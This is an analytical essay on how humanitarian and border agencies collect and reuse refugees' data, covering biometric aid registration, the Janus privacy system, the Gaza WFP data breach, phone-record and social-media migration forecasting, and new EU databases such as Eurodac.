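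The essays that follow are by other writers, who make their own arguments. Massimo Marelli, who led data protection at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes about how agencies depend on suppliers and how this can expose them to cyberattacks. The anthropologist Margie Cheesman doubts that paying aid through a blockchain gives recipients much autonomy, since the agency still chooses the payment company. The sociologist Stephan Scheel shows how German authorities came to use software for managing asylum seekers' housing as an aid to deportation, which he calls "parasitic sovereignty". His case is the closest to what happened to the Rohingya records, because there too a state used a system that had started as a form of care.

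No one in the forum speaks as an aid recipient, as the introduction acknowledges.

### What biometrics can do for aid recipients

Agencies justify biometrics partly by their limited budgets. If one person registers under three names, somebody else may get nothing. Many displaced people have no documents that would reveal the duplication, but a biometric scan can reveal it. This argument has become more pressing since the United States and other donors cut their funding. Scans also protect honest recipients, because an impostor cannot easily collect a ration in their name.

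This meets one of Taylor's objections by giving a humanitarian rather than a commercial reason for collecting the data. But it doesn't give recipients a way to refuse or seek redress, and it justifies only checking for duplicates, not passing records to a telecoms regulator or a foreign government. A fingerprint scanner also can't stop theft that happens before the food reaches the distribution point.

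Other researchers have questioned how passive refugees are. For *Identity at the margins* (2021), Emrys Schoemaker, Dina Baslan and colleagues talked to refugees in Lebanon, Jordan and Uganda, and found that they weighed up and negotiated the identities under which institutions registered them. A person may have reasons to be known as a refugee to one office and as something else to another. The Rohingya went further and protested. *Rethinking Digital Humanitarianism in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (Mazumdar 2024) reports that the people who refused the smart cards ranged from imams to secularists and women working for aid organisations.

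Research like this shows that aid recipients act for themselves, but Taylor's argument about refusal still largely holds. Refugees who choose carefully what to tell an official are coping with a system they cannot leave, and in 2025 Rohingya families who refused biometric registration lost their food aid. The research also suggests that agencies could learn a good deal by asking refugees which uses of their data they would accept.

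A different response is to build a safer check. Kasra EdalatNejad, Wouter Lueks and colleagues, including Marelli, designed a system called Janus around the ICRC's needs and published it in 2024. Janus stores biometric scans in a protected form, unlike an ordinary database, whose owner can read, copy and search them. When someone registers, the system compares her scan with the stored ones without revealing any of them, and shows staff only whether she is already in the programme.

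The team built three versions of Janus. One splits the data and the calculation between two parties, so that neither can read the scans alone. Another compares the scans while they are encrypted, and the third compares them inside sealed-off hardware. They found that Janus could be accurate and fast enough for humanitarian work.

Of all the replies, Janus does the most to limit function creep. A government that demanded the database would get no readable fingerprints to match against its passport applications, and a contractor could learn little from it. But recipients must still give a scan to get food. A false match could still turn away someone who has never registered, and she would have little basis for contesting it if the system returned only a "yes". Janus protects only the biometrics. Myanmar received the Rohingya's names along with their biometric data, and an agency that used Janus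 could still keep a list of names and hand it over.

### The breach in Gaza

On 14 May 2026 attackers broke into the application that people in Gaza use to register themselves for WFP's food and cash. The breach exposed the names, ID numbers and locations of 600,000 households, according to Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a statement by civil society groups and researchers. WFP notified those households by Telegram on 31 May and soon afterwards took the application offline to improve its security. WFP clarified that the attack hit only the self-registration application for Palestine, France 24's *Exclusiva* reports. The attack did not involve Palantir's system.

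More than two million people had registered, almost everyone in Gaza. The form asked about pregnancies and disabilities, family members' ID numbers, and how often and when the household had last moved. WFP used the answers to find the people in greatest need, such as households headed by women. The answers also formed a regularly updated record of where people were during the war. The groups argue that Israel's military used surveillance data to select targets in that war. WFP said it was not aware of any misuse of the stolen data. The groups doubt that WFP could know whether the data had been misused, because The New Humanitarian had reported that the agency had not carried out a risk assessment by 31 May.

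The groups argue, much as Taylor did, that consent cannot be a sufficient basis for collecting people's details when they have no real choice because the alternative is hunger. They want WFP to keep the application switched off until it has assessed the risks, but insist that this must not delay aid. That will be difficult, since WFP still has to find out where two million displaced people are and what they need.

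Access Now and the other signatories also call on regulators and legal authorities to investigate independently. WFP's immunity makes such an investigation hard to enforce. An agency can agree to an outside inquiry, but the people whose addresses were stolen have no obvious way to compel one.

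## Tracking and predicting migration from digital traces

Families in Gaza had to fill in a form before WFP knew where they were, but a phone company knows roughly where its customers are without asking. A researcher with the company's records can follow people who have never given their details to an aid agency or a border guard. In *No place to hide*, Taylor (2016) examined what such a researcher can actually see and what could happen to the people in the records. She drew on 60 interviews about big data in development policy, ten of them with people directly involved in the first major release of phone records from an African country.

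### What a phone record shows

When a customer calls or texts someone, the phone company records the time, the two numbers and the antenna that handled the connection. If a woman makes one call through an antenna in her home town and the next through an antenna near the border, she has probably travelled between them. The records don't show when she left or what route she took. A phone that is switched on also contacts the nearest antenna automatically, which allows much closer tracking. Researchers rarely had access to these signals until after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when epidemiologists used phone locations to study the spread of cholera.

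Taylor's main case is a competition that the French phone company Orange ran in 2012 and 2013 with records from Côte d'Ivoire. Orange anonymised the records and gave them to 150 teams, mostly of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. The records covered 2.5 billion calls and texts among some five million customers, and one file traced the movements of 50,000 people in detail over two weeks. Orange found no data protection law in the country that governed the release, so it relied on its operating licence, which allowed reuse for "research or artistic purposes", and on nondisclosure agreements with the researchers. The competition got little publicity in Côte d'Ivoire, so most of the people in the data had little chance to object.

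Taylor lists several ways to misread records like these. Some people carry several SIM cards to get a signal in remote places, and others share one, so one signal doesn't always mean one person. Someone whose battery runs out still appears to be at the last antenna she used. There are normally more antennas where there are more people, but refugees may flee into a forest or towards a remote border where there are hardly any, so the records can show almost nobody where a large crowd is in serious danger. People who can't afford much credit also make fewer calls and leave fewer traces.

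Local knowledge would help with some of this, but the competition separated those who could do the mathematics from those who knew the country. A Dutch transport researcher who led one of the teams told Taylor it was strange to announce "Here's your transport model" at a conference that nobody from Côte d'Ivoire attended.

The records were also less anonymous than they looked. The computer scientists Sharad and Danezis pointed out that people in a small village may well know who uses the phone most. If that person sold his call history, the buyer could match it to the anonymous records and work outwards to identify many of his neighbours. Even without names, the records can show where a group is, who leads it and when it moves. Orange added an ethical review to its second competition, which used data from Senegal during the Ebola epidemic. The reviewers saw significant potential for misuse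 in proposals to design quarantines based on how groups moved.

Taylor writes that nobody can argue with sharing people's locations to protect them from disease, disaster or conflict, and one of her interviewees thought that failing to analyse the data could sometimes violate people's rights. But she worries that a government could use the same model to decide which border to close as an aid agency uses to decide where to send water. She expected function creep to happen in small steps, with no obvious point at which anyone would stop it. In 2016 this was mostly a prediction. She had no case of a government using phone records to turn migrants back, but she thought that only the lack of an international legal framework for sharing the data was preventing it.

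### From a policy about risk to a product

European governments had a strong reason to want forecasts of migration after 2015, when more than 1.2 million people applied for asylum in the EU for the first time. In *A Crisis of Opportunity*, Taylor and Meissner (2020) argue that technology firms presented intertwined political and humanitarian problems as problems of missing information, which they could then offer to supply. The article, first published online in 2019, draws on about 200 formal and informal interviews between 2012 and 2019, many of them at industry and humanitarian events, and on what the researchers observed in advisory groups and public discussions. It quotes very few of these conversations, so it is more useful for understanding how the market might work than for judging its size.

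The process starts with officials, who in a 2011 EU policy paper called for a "risk-based approach" to irregular migration and greater use of technology. In 2017 the European Commission and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, launched a joint plan called Big Data for Migration. At one workshop, a policymaker said that data with a large margin of error would be better than none.

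A firm that wants to sell to these officials has to define "risk" as something a computer can count. No dataset records the intention to migrate, so the analyst picks a proxy, such as tweeting about a particular place or moving in a group from one town to another. The people counted this way may not have crossed any border. National statisticians have to explain how they define a migrant, but a company can choose the definition that suits its customer. Taylor and Meissner expect it to choose the proxy closest to what the customer already fears.

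The result is what the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson call a data double, a profile that an analyst assembles from a person's digital traces and that officials then act on in place of the person. If the analyst decides that a certain Arabic word means someone is about to leave, everybody who used the word in another sense gets the same label, and the mistake may recur thousands of times. A Syrian woman whose tweet was misread cannot correct the mistake, because she doesn't know that anyone has interpreted it. An outside expert cannot easily find the mistake either once the firm has packaged the results using its own data and methods. People in her position can hardly use the freedom to withdraw, which is part of Taylor's idea of data justice.

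Finally, the product supports the policy that created the demand for it. Border agencies pay for warnings about arrivals, and these warnings make migration look even more like a threat to be managed, which Taylor and Meissner call a "self-reinforcing cycle". They contrast this with the work of statistical offices, whose figures other people can break down and use for other purposes, such as showing which migrants are themselves at risk.

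Taylor and Meissner's most striking evidence of how firms saw migrants comes from a meeting on humanitarian data in October 2015. A senior Microsoft executive described the company's proposals to European police and governments for analysing the posts and videos of Syrians waiting at the Hungarian border. The executive said that, for analysis, a refugee camp was "something you can treat as a prison". People would eventually come out, and the aim was then to track them and prevent them "from offending again". The proposals treated the Syrians as offenders because the software was suited to tracking offenders. These were sales proposals, however, and Taylor and Meissner do not report that any government accepted them.

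### The Dutch trial

They examine one project more closely. In 2017 the consultancy CGI proposed several trials to CBS, the Dutch national statistics office, including one to forecast migration. Using 2015 data on Syrians, the team checked whether the number of Arabic posts that seemed to express a wish to leave rose and fell with the movements of people visible in satellite images.

The posts came mainly from Twitter, because Twitter was open to researchers. The team had one Arabic speaker, who recruited others from his own networks. It had no Syrians who could explain posts in context and no translators for Syria's other languages. The sample therefore consisted of people who wrote publicly, in Arabic and mostly on Twitter, about what looked like migration. Nobody could tell how closely they resembled the rest of the refugees. Even if the posts had closely matched refugees' movements, that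 would have shown only that the two were correlated in 2015, not that posts could predict where people would go next.

The CBS project manager told Taylor and Meissner that the relevant information on social media was "too limited to use as a reliable source" on refugee flows. The work nevertheless attracted interest from Frontex, the EU's border agency, as well as from IOM, the EU's asylum office and SatCen, which supplied Frontex with satellite data. CGI was keen to continue.

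If accuracy had been the border agencies' main concern, the finding should have put them off, but they were still interested. Taylor and Meissner think that merely completing the project came to count as success, so a working system could attract the agencies even though it revealed little about refugees.

There are more innocent explanations. An agency might study a failed trial to avoid repeating it, and an asylum office has good reason to estimate how many beds it will need. Taylor and Meissner do not say what any of the four organisations did with the results. CBS said it stopped because it had found neither a client nor other funding, which fits poorly with an argument about a thriving market. Taylor and Meissner chose the project because it was an early example of the market they describe, so it can't show what is typical. They also do not trace any decision about a migrant back to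 it. The last step of their cycle, in which the product strengthens the policy, therefore has the least evidence.

Secrecy makes that step hard to check. In 2019 somebody made a freedom-of-information request to Frontex for its documents on the Big Data for Migration projects. Frontex found 28 and refused to release 27 of them, Taylor reported in 2021. It said that disclosure would harm commercial interests and that it could find no overriding public interest in publication. Taylor objects to this reasoning, as she did in the case of Amazon and the British health service. Frontex's reply does not show whether it had bought or used anything. Because of the refusal, neither Taylor nor her critics can find out whether the Dutch trial was typical.

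### Could the same data protect people?

By contrast, Ana Beduschi, a human rights lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues in *The Big Data of International Migration* (2018) that states can and should use big data to protect migrants. Human rights treaties require states not only to refrain from harming people but also to take steps to protect their lives and prevent torture and slavery. Beduschi reasons that if new technology lets a government find people at risk of drowning or being trafficked, the government may have a duty to use it.

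Taylor has some evidence that digital traces contain information about migration. The Pew Research Center found that Arabic-language searches for "Greece" made in Turkey closely followed the number of refugees crossing the Aegean in 2015 and 2016. A government that watched such searches could prepare housing and school places before people arrived.

By Beduschi's account, European governments in 2015 already had ordinary statistics and warnings from Frontex about the effects of the war in Syria, and she thinks they could have responded much better if they had paid attention. This suggests that better forecasts would not have helped, because governments ignored the ones they had. The duty she proposes also covers only people on a state's territory, including its territorial waters, or in an area it effectively controls. She leaves aside the separate rules on rescue on the high seas, although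 many migrants are in great danger there.

*Key opportunities and challenges for the use of big data in migration* (Franklinos, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gives more practical examples. The article grew out of a 2019 workshop in London, and two of its ten authors worked for IOM's system for tracking displacement. Researchers in Bangladesh combined phone records with satellite data and found that people moved for hours or weeks because of floods. Surveys often miss such short moves. Other teams have used satellite images to map refugee settlements, which can help get healthcare to the people living there. During the Covid-19 pandemic, IOM worked with Flowminder, an organisation that analyses phone data, to learn where people were passing through and plan public health measures.

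Franklinos and colleagues cite the Dutch trial as a warning about building assumptions into data, and they worry that health surveillance could take away the protection undocumented migrants get from being invisible. They also point out that the UN's guidelines on handling data in emergencies have no legal force. People at the workshop agreed that researchers should first ask why they need more data and whether migrants would want them to have it.

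Taylor and Meissner reply that Beduschi's proposal works only if the people using the data see migration as a risk to the migrant. The customers who make this kind of analysis profitable mostly want to manage migration, and they see the migrant as a risk to the state. When a boat appears on a screen, one user may send a rescue ship, while another may send a patrol to turn it back.

This is a strong reply to the hope that states will choose to use the technology kindly, but it doesn't rule out every use. After a flood, the authorities generally have little reason to stop people from reaching safety, and the agency that wants the forecast also wants to help them. The two sides are closest on cases like these and furthest apart on people approaching the border of a rich country, where the government that would have to rescue them may also want to keep them out.

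Beduschi herself has since become more worried about this. In *International migration management in the age of artificial intelligence* she warned that AI could become another political tool for keeping asylum seekers away. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in international migration management* (2025) she called on states to be more open about how they use it, a kind of openness that would have changed the response to the request for Frontex's documents.

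### What EU law restrains

Taylor and Meissner wrote in 2020 that the problem with data doubles was political rather than one of data protection, but data protection law has had some effect. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, warned the EU's asylum office about its use of social media to monitor migrants in North Africa. Meissner and Taylor (2024), in *Migration information infrastructures*, explain that such monitoring lacked a clear enough legal basis for collecting and storing the data. Many projects went on hold. Others continued where European rules did not apply, or were presented as tests of technology rather than migration monitoring.

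Their larger worry is that data loses legal protection as it changes hands. A phone company collects location records to send out bills. It may then remove the names and give the records to a research project, whose estimates end up in a system for controlling migration. The company has then helped to control migration, possibly without knowing or intending it. Meissner and Taylor think ethics guidelines for researchers are too weak a remedy, because they usually cover how to do a project properly and rarely whether anyone should do it. They want researchers to find out who built each system, who owns it and who profits from it.

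The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves a similar gap. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to assess whether an individual poses a risk of irregular migration. A forecast that 10,000 people will reach a border next month is not about any individual, so the system that produces it probably falls outside that category, even if a government responds by closing the border to all of them.

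### Europe's new databases

The large systems that the EU has switched on since 2025 identify individual people from their bodies and documents. The main one for refugees is Eurodac, the EU's asylum database. eu-LISA, the agency that runs it, says a new version started on 12 June 2026. Besides comparing fingerprints, as the old version did, it processes facial images, holds more information about each person, and connects to other EU databases on borders, migration and security through a shared identity store and a search portal.

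EU law now requires national authorities to take biometrics from people as young as six and to record details such as name, date of birth and nationality, along with a copy of any identity document, according to the Council of the EU. Until 2026 the minimum age was 14. The rules apply to asylum seekers, refugees who come through resettlement schemes, and people caught crossing a border irregularly, among others. A summary by Université Côte d'Azur adds people rescued at sea, and notes that trained officials must handle children in a child-friendly way. The system still keeps asylum seekers' data for ten years, but now keeps some other groups' data for longer than before. The rules will cover people with temporary protection from June 2029.

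If a family lands in Italy with a seven-year-old and later travels to Germany, a German official who scans the child's fingerprints can now find the Italian record. Under the old rules, that record would not have existed. The EU calls the onward journey a secondary movement. Eurodac used to serve mainly to settle which country should examine an asylum claim, but Poland's data protection authority, UODO, describes the new version as a broader tool of migration policy, partly meant to prevent unauthorised secondary movements. Authorities can also use it to investigate terrorism and serious crime, according to EUAA's *Eurodac system*. This is function creep by Taylor's definition, although legislators approved the new purposes openly and anyone can read them, which is not true of the Big Data for Migration documents.

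The Star's *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reported technical faults, including in the Netherlands, and said several countries lacked the facilities for the new border screening. The screening gives authorities up to seven days to check and register someone who arrives irregularly.

Two other systems deal with ordinary visitors. The Entry/Exit System records non-EU travellers on short stays and became fully operational on 10 April 2026. ETIAS, a travel permit system, will assess people from visa-exempt countries before they set off, so it is the closest of the three to a prediction about someone who has not yet arrived. The EU postponed it indefinitely in August because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, according to Corry (2026) in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*. Uss (2026) reported in *Europe’s EES and ETIAS Have Different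 Uses for U.S. Travelers* that it was still not taking applications in late October. Syrians and Afghans need visas to enter the EU, so ETIAS would not apply to them.
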